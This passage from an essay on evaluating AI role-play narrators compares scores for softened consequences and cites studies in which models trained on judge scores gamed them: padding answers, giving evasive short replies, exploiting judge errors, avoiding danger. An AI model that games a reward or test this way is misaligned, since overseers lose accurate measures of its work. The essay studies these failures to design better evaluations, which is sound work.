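The factors are the number of consequential moments per turn, their average warranted severity, and the share of the warranted severity that the narrator delivered. The identity holds because *n* cancels and because subtracting the averted severity from Σ*w* leaves Σ*d*, the total severity delivered.

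| Narrator | Moments per turn | Average warranted severity | Share of severity delivered | Delivered severity per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 6 | 0.817 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.1 | 7 | 0.286 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.025 | 1.8 | 0.222 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.25 | 1.96 | 0.490 | 0.24 |
| E | 0.025 | 1 | 1 | 0.025 |

A delivers 0.2 × 6 × 0.817 = 0.98 units of severity per turn. That is 39 times as much as E, even though E follows through on every harm and A does not, because A has eight times as many consequential moments and they are six times as severe on average.

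A delivers 98 times as much severity per turn as C. The danger staged accounts for a factor of about 27 (8 × 3.3) and follow-through for a factor of 3.7. By contrast, A stages 1.7 times as much danger as B but is 2.9 times as likely to deliver each point of severity, so a softening score captures most of the difference between the two.

A player who complains that nothing bad ever happens is objecting to low delivered severity. The share of severity averted measures only one of the three factors that make up delivered severity, and a cautious narrator can keep the other two close to zero.

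### Surgeons who could choose their patients

Published death rates after heart bypass surgery had the same weakness. New York began publishing each hospital's rate in December 1990, and Pennsylvania did so in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But bypass surgery is usually elective, so surgeons could decline to operate on patients they expected to do badly, and those patients would not count in the rate.

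Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened. They used records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in the two states with those in the rest of the country. They studied bypass surgery patients separately from people who went to hospital with a heart attack. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over which heart attack patients they admit.

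After the states began publishing the rates, bypass patients were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill than the trend elsewhere predicted, judging by their hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year. Heart-attack patients showed no such decline. In one survey the study cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

Among people who had surgery, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies had found a similar fall in New York and credited better care. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to a healthier mix of surgery patients, because results for heart-attack patients were worse. Among those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The effect on their death rate is less certain because it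 was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

The study covers only the first few years of the report cards, and it also found a benefit, because more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. Surgeons were responding to a public ranking, whereas a narrator may stage mild danger out of habit. But a narrator that stages only mild danger can have a lower softening rate without becoming stricter, just as a surgeon who operates only on healthier patients can have a lower death rate without becoming more skilled.

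Adjusting for illness didn't prevent the selection, and Dranove and colleagues give several possible reasons. Surgeons know things about a patient that aren't in the statistics. Weaker hospitals also have a particular reason to prefer healthy patients, because their results on those patients look almost as good as the best hospitals' results. Narrators are similarly hard to tell apart on minor injuries, because one that would soften every death can still describe a grazed knee as faithfully as one that would soften nothing.

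### Police stops and the encounters nobody recorded

Selection can also hide a bias in the recorded cases. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) examines studies that use police records to test whether officers treat people of different races differently. These records cover the people whom officers stopped but not those they saw and let pass. If officers stop Black pedestrians on slight suspicion and white pedestrians only on strong suspicion, the white people in the records will tend to pose more of a threat. Equal use of force in the records would then conceal unequal treatment.

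Knox and colleagues reanalysed about five million police stops in New York City between 2003 and 2013. Officers used force against Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times. An analysis that ignores bias in the decision to stop someone implies that 10% of those cases would not have happened if the person had been white. After correcting for that bias, they put the figure at 39%.

The correction relies on an outside estimate of the share of stops that were discriminatory, which is about a third for Black civilians. This share cannot be estimated from the police records, because they are compatible with almost any value. A *Corrigendum* (2026) fixes a coding error in one of the article's tables and reports that no substantive conclusion changes.

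A role-play transcript can hide leniency in the same way. Suppose a player sends characters towards lethal danger 100 times. The narrator replaces 80 of the dangers with something harmless before establishing them, then softens 4 of the remaining 20. Its softening rate is 20%, the same as narrator A's, but the characters escape lethal harm 84 times out of 100. The tester would need a record of the 80 dangers that never appeared to discover this.

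### What happens when developers train on a score

Researchers have not reported training a narrator on any of the softening scores. When they have trained models on similar scores for other tasks, the models have often learned to raise the score without doing the task better.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical questions. A judge model marked each answer against a checklist, and training rewarded answers that met more of the criteria. Three stronger models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when using the checklist, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

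In some experiments, the training judge makes mistakes that the model learns to exploit. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose answers included claims that they were correct. Its average score was 0.83, but fell to 0.42 when a judge regraded the answers without crediting those claims. The medical result is more relevant to avoidance because the judge usually applied the checklist correctly, but the checklist left out much of what makes an answer good. Softening scores likewise leave out how much danger the narrator stages, so even a perfect judge would reward a narrator that stages none.

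Factual accuracy is a closer parallel, because a model can increase its share of correct claims by making fewer claims. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training that rewarded long answers only if every claim was correct, with a small penalty for answers that gave little information. On one test, the model Qwen3-4B's share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 52.2%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 5.2. The average number of correct claims per answer therefore fell from about 4.8 to 2.7.

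The researchers call this brevity "an evasive strategy". In another version of the training, the judge also checked a summary of the model's reasoning, and the number of correct claims per answer rose to about 6.1. When the researchers rewarded the number of claims directly, the answers grew longer but less accurate.

D lowers its softening rate by padding, and a model trained for factuality has done something similar. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to increase its share of correct claims. The share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, and the number of correct claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0. But a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. When the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model replied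 that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Those facts raise the share of correct claims, much as D's 48 scrapes lower its softening rate.

The closest of these experiments to role-play, in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), simulated conversation. Models trained on a judge's score learned to write long, repetitive replies, and one example is excessively polite and repeatedly affirming. The researchers filtered out some of these habits and added a reward based on length, but the models developed other habits.

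Avoidance is a strong candidate for the first shortcut a narrator would learn, though this is uncertain. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a model already produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs in which a model exploited the judge, it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest product. Those answers were junk responses to mathematics problems, so rare that the researchers had to add them to the training data. Mild danger is probably much more common in a narrator's ordinary output, and no softening score penalises it.

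### What the remedies catch

Fixed scenarios are the strongest remedy because the tester decides the number and severity of the dangers. Narrator E can't replace a lethal fall with a scrape if the scene already has the courier missing the far edge of a thirty-metre chasm. If it narrates the death, its earlier games were mild because it staged little danger, not because it refused to follow through, but if it adds a ledge to save the courier, its earlier score of zero was misleading.

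The tester should calculate the score only from the harms written into the scenes. Otherwise, a narrator could dilute the score by inventing minor harms. If the narrator reveals partway through a scene that a chasm is only three metres deep, that still counts as softening.

A developer who trains a narrator on published scenes might teach it to narrate harsh consequences only in those scenes, so the tester should keep some scenes private.

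For free play, reporting how much danger the narrator staged beside its softening rate exposes most avoidance. E's 0% is much less impressive given that it staged only 2.5 consequential moments per 100 turns, all of them scrapes. But average severity isn't enough to expose padding. D's average of 1.96 is only slightly higher than C's 1.8, although D staged two deaths among its scrapes and C staged none. Listing how many harms came due at each severity level, and how many the narrator softened, shows that D averted both deaths.

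A story may contain little danger because the player avoided risks, not because the narrator softened the consequences. To address an equivalent problem in police research, Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to record every passing car, whether or not an officer stops it, and then matching the cars to police records. A role-play judge could similarly list every risky action the player attempts, such as entering a wolf's den, and note whether any danger followed. If one narrator stages a harm after half of these actions and another after a twentieth, the player's caution can't fully explain the difference. This proposal has no published test, and it would miss a narrator that avoids danger by never mentioning a den.

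It would be unwise to use the amount of danger as a training reward. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding detail as well as accuracy increased both, but a judge then preferred the new answers even less often, at 36.9%. Adding a separate reward for answers that a judge preferred overall raised that figure to 54.4%. A narrator rewarded for staging danger might likewise fill the game with dangers unrelated to the story.

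Having the narrator record the stakes before each roll addresses both vague dangers and single rescues that avert several harms. The narrator writes down what will happen if the roll fails, either in a message to the player or in a hidden log. If three entries specify serious injuries and one healer prevents them all, the judge can count three averted harms. But the narrator may state low stakes and then follow through on them, so the tester still needs to report how much danger the narrator put in the story.

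A game can also take some of these choices away from the narrator. In the system built by Berlaimont and colleagues, a program places enemies on a random map, so the narrator cannot fill it with inns. A fight starts when an enemy comes into view after a player moves. The program also sets each enemy's health, armour and accuracy, and a twenty-sided die settles the players' actions. However, the model still decides what each enemy does on its turn, and a lenient model could spare the players by having enemies heal their allies instead of attacking.

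### The needlessly cruel narrator

A narrator can also get a perfect score by being too harsh. Suppose narrator H runs 200 turns in which 20 minor harms should occur, and turns every one into a serious injury. A failed jump over a ditch breaks the courier's leg, and a splinter leads to the loss of a hand. H has softened nothing, so all its scores are zero.

H's delivered severity gives it away. Twenty minor harms over 200 turns should produce 0.1 points of severity per turn, but H delivers 20 × 5 ÷ 200 = 0.5. The missing term is unwarranted severity, which is the sum of *d* − *w* over every harm that was worse than it should have been:

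delivered severity per turn = warranted severity per turn × (1 − share of severity averted) + unwarranted severity per turn

The sum should include harms with no prior cause, such as a roof that falls on the courier without a roll or a warning, and count their warranted severity as zero. A narrator can inflict such a harm on any turn, so it is better to divide cruelty by the number of turns than by the number of consequential moments.

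Cruelty needs its own measure because a model can get worse in ways that a score doesn't cover. In the checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, criteria that rewarded including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. After training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but its result on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A softening score is even narrower because it measures only one fault. Training a narrator on that score alone would not penalize it for turning a stumble into a death.

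Fixed scenes can also test for cruelty if some of them call for minor harm or none. A tester could adapt CoC-Seduce's routine scenes, which don't need a dice roll, to see whether the narrator inflicts needless injuries.

A narrator can hide cruelty by raising the stakes in advance, just as it can hide leniency by lowering them. If it declares that every puddle is bottomless, each drowning counts as warranted and the unwarranted severity is zero. Measuring the amount of danger staged would reveal this too, because the courier would risk death just by crossing a street. Whether that much danger is a fault depends on what the player asked for.

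## How can a tester find out which score tracks softening best?

No published study appears to have compared the three scores on role-play transcripts. The closest benchmarks, *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* and *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, don't score softened consequences. Testers therefore have to run the comparison themselves, and work in other fields suggests three ways to do it.

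Ranking some narrators under each score and comparing the lists won't show which score tracks softening best. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) had experts mark four models' answers to 31 questions about Saudi dialect. Each answer earned points for correct content and lost points for errors, and the researchers divided the result by the points available. GPT-5.6 made the fewest errors, 103 against Kimi K3's 114, but Kimi K3 had the higher average score per question, 53.1% to 52.6%. Pooling the points from all the questions before dividing put GPT-5.6 ahead, 54.3% to 52.9%. The paper calls its ranking stable under both kinds of average, although the top two models swap places. The data can't show which model understands the dialect better, because the study has no measure of that apart from the scores.

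### Narrators whose softening is known

A tester can get an independent answer by deciding in advance how much each narrator softens. A program rolls the dice, looks up the harm that is due and decides, at a set rate, whether to soften it and by how much. It passes that decision to a model, which only writes the scene. If the program reduces the courier's fatal fall to a bruise, the model can add a ledge or a thorn bush that breaks the fall. The program records the true warranted and delivered severity of every moment in a hidden log, while the judge sees only the transcript.

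Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested their evaluation tool, *Bloom*, in a similar way. They used hidden instructions to give models ten unusual traits, such as flattery or growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on. For each trait, Bloom ran 50 test conversations with the altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, and the researchers repeated this three times. A judge that couldn't see the instructions scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly it showed the trait. The share of conversations that scored at least 7 separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one.

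A softening test could fail for the same reason if it used an ordinary model as its strict narrator. A model told to narrate a death may add a rescue, so a person should check a sample of scenes against the log. Wayfarer, which Latitude trained to let characters fail, may be a better strict narrator.

Gupta and colleagues also labelled 40 conversations by hand to check the judge. The best of 11 judge models, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human labels, where 1 is perfect, and the next best had 0.75. Those two models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the two models' mistakes. The 40 conversations covered behaviours such as blackmail and sycophancy, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well a model can spot softened consequences in a story.

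Telling an altered model from an ordinary one is also easier than ranking several degrees of the same trait. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) trained three versions of a model, with increasing intensity, to protect living things when making business decisions. They put each version under pressure, for example by setting a quota or threatening to decommission it. On their scale, 0 means the model never chose the irreversibly harmful option. The untrained model scored 0.250 and all three trained versions scored below 0.09, so the score easily separated trained from untrained models. But it ranked the trained versions backwards, with the lightest training at 0.004, the middle one at 0.027 and the heaviest at 0.086.

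The score may still have measured behaviour correctly, since heavier training may have made the model less reliable under pressure. The program should therefore decide what happens at every moment, because a tester who just tells three models to be slightly, fairly and very lenient doesn't know how much each will soften. The experiment was also small, with one run per model and 22 relevant scenarios at each level of pressure. When Northen and Wang reran the untrained model with a newer version of the software, its score fell from 0.250 to 0.196, a change two-thirds as large as the spread among the trained versions.

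Northen and Wang accept a measure of training intensity only if its rank correlation with the true order is at least 0.90. With three models, that requires a perfect ranking, which a random score would produce one time in six. With six narrators, the same threshold allows one pair of neighbours in the ranking to swap places, and a random score would pass only one time in 120. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of steps between neighbouring levels at which the score rises. It varied the evidence for 109 psychological constructs over four levels. When the evidence was a written narrative, its own model's scores rose on 94.7% of the steps, and those of four other systems rose on 68.0% to 94.3%. A random score would rise on about half.

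The tester also has to choose what to vary. In this constructed example, five planted narrators each run 200 turns, with a new character after each death. The weights are again 1, 5 and 25, and a softened harm disappears completely. The table gives the expected results.

| Narrator | Harms due (minor / serious / fatal) | Harms softened (minor / serious / fatal) | Raw count | Severity-weighted score | Softening rate | Share of severity averted |
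|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 / 10 / 10 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 4 | 32 | 10% | 10% |
| Q | 20 / 10 / 10 | 6 / 3 / 3 | 12 | 96 | 30% | 30% |
| R | 40 / 20 / 20 | 4 / 2 / 2 | 8 | 64 | 10% | 10% |
| S | 20 / 10 / 10 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 8 | 8 | 20% | 2.5% |
| T | 20 / 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 8 | 8 | 200 | 20% | 62.5% |

All four scores triple from P to Q, so a test that varies only the rate of softening can't distinguish between them. R softens consequences at the same rate as P, but its game has twice as much danger, which raises only the raw count and the weighted score. S and T have the same count and rate, even though S spares characters scrapes and T spares them death.

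Whether T is softer than S depends on what the tester means by softening, so an experiment cannot settle it. The tester has to choose a definition first, and the expected scores then follow from arithmetic. An experiment can show how reliable each score is when the sample is small and the judge makes mistakes. Suppose P softens each harm with a probability of 10% and Q with a probability of 30%, independently of the other harms. After one session each, the softening rate correctly ranks Q as softer about 98% of the time. The share of severity averted does so only about 93% of the time, because it depends heavily on ten fatal moments.

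A tester can work out figures like these by simulation before paying to run any model. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses this method to compare seven measures of how people respond to harmful content, with 30 simulated raters and 1,000 items. In one pattern, called "conservative", the raters score only high-severity items above zero. A tester could similarly simulate a role-play judge that overlooks every softened scrape, or half of the delivered ones, to see which score is distorted most.

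The planted narrators should include an overly cautious one. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did something similar with emotional-support chatbots. They instructed one model to play five characters: an ideal supporter, a flatterer, one that pushes advice, one that shows no emotion and one that only refuses and refers the user to a helpline. They predicted 16 orderings among these characters, and 13 held.

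All three failures involved the character that refuses. It scored 2.0 out of 10 on restraint in giving advice, even though it never gives any, while the advice-pusher scored 2.4 and the flatterer 7.0. Huang and colleagues count this in the rubric's favour, because the rubric treated refusal as deflection rather than restraint. That is reasonable, but they hadn't registered their predictions in advance, and it is easy to find a good explanation for a failed prediction afterwards. A role-play tester should write down beforehand how the cautious narrator ought to score. If it reduces every danger, such as a ravine to a ditch, and then delivers the minor consequence, such as wet boots, all four softening scores will be zero. Including it therefore tests whether the habit shows up in the tester's separate figures for danger.

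Planted softening may be easier to spot than natural softening, because a model told to rescue the courier may write an obvious rescue. A tester should therefore repeat the comparison with unaltered narrators in fixed scenarios, where the due harm is still known.

### Pairs on which two scores disagree

Planted narrators can't show whether readers would call T softer than S. To find that out, a tester can choose pairs of transcripts that two scores rank in opposite order and ask readers which narrator softened more.

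Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, ran this kind of test on software that reads text from images. The standard measure, the character error rate, is the number of character errors divided by the length of the correct text. Nguyen and Zang keep the denominator, but instead of counting each error as 1, they have a model judge assign it a severity between 0 and 1. An error that readers can easily correct gets a low severity, while one that silently changes a name can get a 1. Because both measures divide by text length, the test bears on whether to add weights but not on whether to normalize.

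The researchers selected pairs of transcriptions that the weighted and plain rates ranked in opposite order, and asked readers to choose the better one in each pair. Readers' choices matched the weighted rate's ranking on 71% of the English pairs, 79% of the Vietnamese and 78% of the Chinese. The researchers excluded pairs on which readers had no clear majority.

A simpler change to the plain rate, ignoring spaces, punctuation and capital letters as many benchmarks do, achieved part of this improvement. Nguyen and Zang call the result a "normalized" rate, meaning that the text is cleaned up, not that errors are divided by opportunities. On the same pairs, readers agreed with it 58% of the time in English, 80% in Vietnamese and 60% in Chinese. When readers rated whole transcriptions, it matched their ratings at least as well as the weighted rate did, with rank correlations of 0.93, 0.90 and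 0.76 in the three languages against 0.89, 0.87 and 0.76.

These results are compatible. Whole transcriptions range from nearly perfect to badly garbled, so the number of real errors is probably enough to rank most of them. Severity matters more when two transcriptions are close. In the English pairs where removing trivial errors didn't change the plain rate's ranking, readers' preferences matched the weighted rate 77% of the time and the cleaned-up rate 9% of the time, though there were only 22 such pairs.

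The same may be true of softening. A plain rate that ignores scrapes might rank most narrators well enough, with severity weights needed mainly for close cases. In the original five-narrator example, counting only serious and fatal harms breaks the tie between A and B, giving A 20% and B 40%, without anyone choosing a weight for death.

However, weights may do worse in role-play. A judge can see a transcription error in the text but has to infer an averted harm, and judges often disagree about severity. Nguyen and Zang's readers also studied guidelines that taught the same idea of severity as the judge's instructions, which may have favoured the weighted rate. A role-play tester should let readers choose before showing them any severity scale.

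The readers need the rules and the dice rolls, and the tester should ask them which narrator held back more of the harm that was due. If the tester asks which story they prefer, the answers will partly measure their taste for gentle stories. The transcripts should also be short enough to read in full, because someone who skims may remember three dramatic incidents and forget twenty minor ones.

If readers side with one score 70% of the time, a tester needs about 47 pairs to show that this differs from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success. If they side with it 60% of the time, the tester needs about 194. The tester should also report how often the scores disagree, because even a score that readers always side with will change few rankings if disagreements are rare. Among the ten pairs of narrators from A to E, the softening rate and the share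 of severity averted rank only one pair, A and D, in opposite orders. The raw count and the weighted score do so for three.

### Criteria from outside the scores

A tester can also compare the scores with a measure that doesn't use a list of softened moments. Sui and colleagues did this with EQ-Bench, a popular judge-based rubric that ranked leading models' stories above fiction from *The New Yorker*. Their tension measure, 100-Endings, has a model make 100 guesses at each point in a story, and it reversed that ranking. On average, 76.5% of the guesses were wrong for the *New Yorker* stories and 63.0% for stories by the ten top-ranked models, with two collections of amateur fiction in between. In the last fifth of each story, the gap widened to 60.7% against 21.5%.

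This shows that the two measures capture different things, but it proves 100-Endings right only if *New Yorker* stories really have more tension. Sui and colleagues also tested 100-Endings directly by having five expert annotators rate the tension of six model-written stories. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.657 with the measure. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because with six stories a correlation has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level.

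Softening should often make a story easier to predict. The courier's jump is fatal 55% of the time, so under a strict narrator, someone who always guesses the likelier outcome is wrong 45% of the time. If the narrator softens 80% of the deaths, the courier dies 11% of the time, and the same person is wrong only 11% of the time.

But softening can have the opposite effect when the jump is more dangerous. If the jump is fatal 95% of the time, the error rate in guessing the outcome is 5% for a strict narrator and 47.5% for one that softens half of the deaths. The measure would then score the softer narrator as more tense, so a tester should use it only to compare games with similar odds. Sui and colleagues describe unpredictability as necessary for tension but not sufficient, since an incoherent story is also hard to predict.

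Readers' sense of the stakes is a more direct criterion. The tester can pause a transcript before a dangerous roll and ask readers how likely the narrator is to let the character die if the roll fails. If the narrator has already saved three falling characters by having them land on a ledge, readers should expect another rescue. The tester can then calculate each score from the play up to that point and see which one best matches the readers' answers. Every narrator should face the same dangers in this test, because a story in which the worst danger is stepping in a ditch has low stakes even if the narrator never softens a consequence.

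General satisfaction would be a poor substitute. Huang and colleagues compared their rubric's scores with ratings people gave after real support conversations. The rank correlation was 0.17 with how empathetic people found their supporter and 0.06 with how much their distress had eased. Most ratings of the supporters were 4 or 5 out of 5, which left little variation for any rubric to match. Satisfaction would be even less useful as a test of softening if players enjoy being rescued.

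The narrator's later behaviour is another possible criterion. A tester could calculate all four scores from free play, put the same narrators in new lethal scenes, and see which score best predicts which narrators let the character die. This avoids questions of taste, but lethal scenes favour scores that give death a large weight, so the tester should include minor and serious harms too. Role-play researchers don't appear to have tried this test or the test of readers' expectations.

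### How many moments a comparison needs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the required number of questions before comparing two models. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this for two success rates, and the same approach works for two softening rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

moments per narrator = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling a rate of 20% from one of 30% takes 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 moments per narrator. That is 8 sessions of narrator A's game, which has 40 consequential moments in 200 turns, or 58 sessions of C's, which has 5. Telling 20% from 40% takes about 80 moments, but telling 20% from 25% takes about 1,090.

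These figures are for the softening rate. With the mix of harms that P and Q face, a tester would need about 2.5 times as many moments to use the share of severity averted instead, because fatal harms dominate that score. To compare softening rates for fatal harms alone, a tester would need about 49 sessions like A's, since each session has only six fatal harms.

The formula also assumes that moments are independent, but those within one story aren't, partly because the narrator's earlier text usually stays in its context. If a ledge saved the courier on turn 20, the narrator can repeat the idea on turn 60, or treat the courier as someone who always survives. *AMEL* (2026) found that earlier messages in a conversation shift a model's later judgments, though the average effect was small (0.17 standard deviations).

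Statisticians correct for this dependence with the design effect, which is the factor by which the sample has to grow:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of moments in a session, and *ρ* is the correlation between moments from the same session. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with ten test items per group, a correlation of 0.1 and a design effect of 1.9. At the same correlation, A's 40 moments per session give a design effect of 4.9, so the comparison needs 36 sessions like A's instead of 8. C's five moments per session give a design effect of 1.4, which raises the number of sessions needed from 58 to 82.

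The correlation is hard to guess. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates the design effect for nine pairs of models on a large question benchmark, treating each subject as a group. The median was 1.88, but two pairs had values of 6.7 and 31.5 because the gap between the models in each of those pairs came mostly from particular subjects. A role-play tester should estimate the correlation from a pilot with as many separate sessions as possible.

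Longer sessions are an inefficient way to get more evidence. If moments within a session have a correlation of 0.1, A's 40 moments provide about as much evidence as eight independent ones, and no session of any length can provide more than ten would. Running each fixed scene in its own session avoids most of this problem, but the scenes should be different. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, those that nearly always or almost never brought out the behaviour gave similar results on every run. Repeating 29 scenes ten times would therefore give a tester less information than running 290 different scenes once.

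Asking the same judge again adds little too. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by one model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Asking a different judge adds more. Huang and colleagues found that scores varied about 15 times as much between judges as between repeated ratings by the same judge.

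*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, so reporting the uncertainty of a small pilot needs special care. When questions came in groups, a Bayesian model that included the grouping was the only one of the methods it compared that gave accurate intervals at every sample size. The equivalent for role-play is a model in which each session has its own softening rate, varying around the narrator's overall rate.
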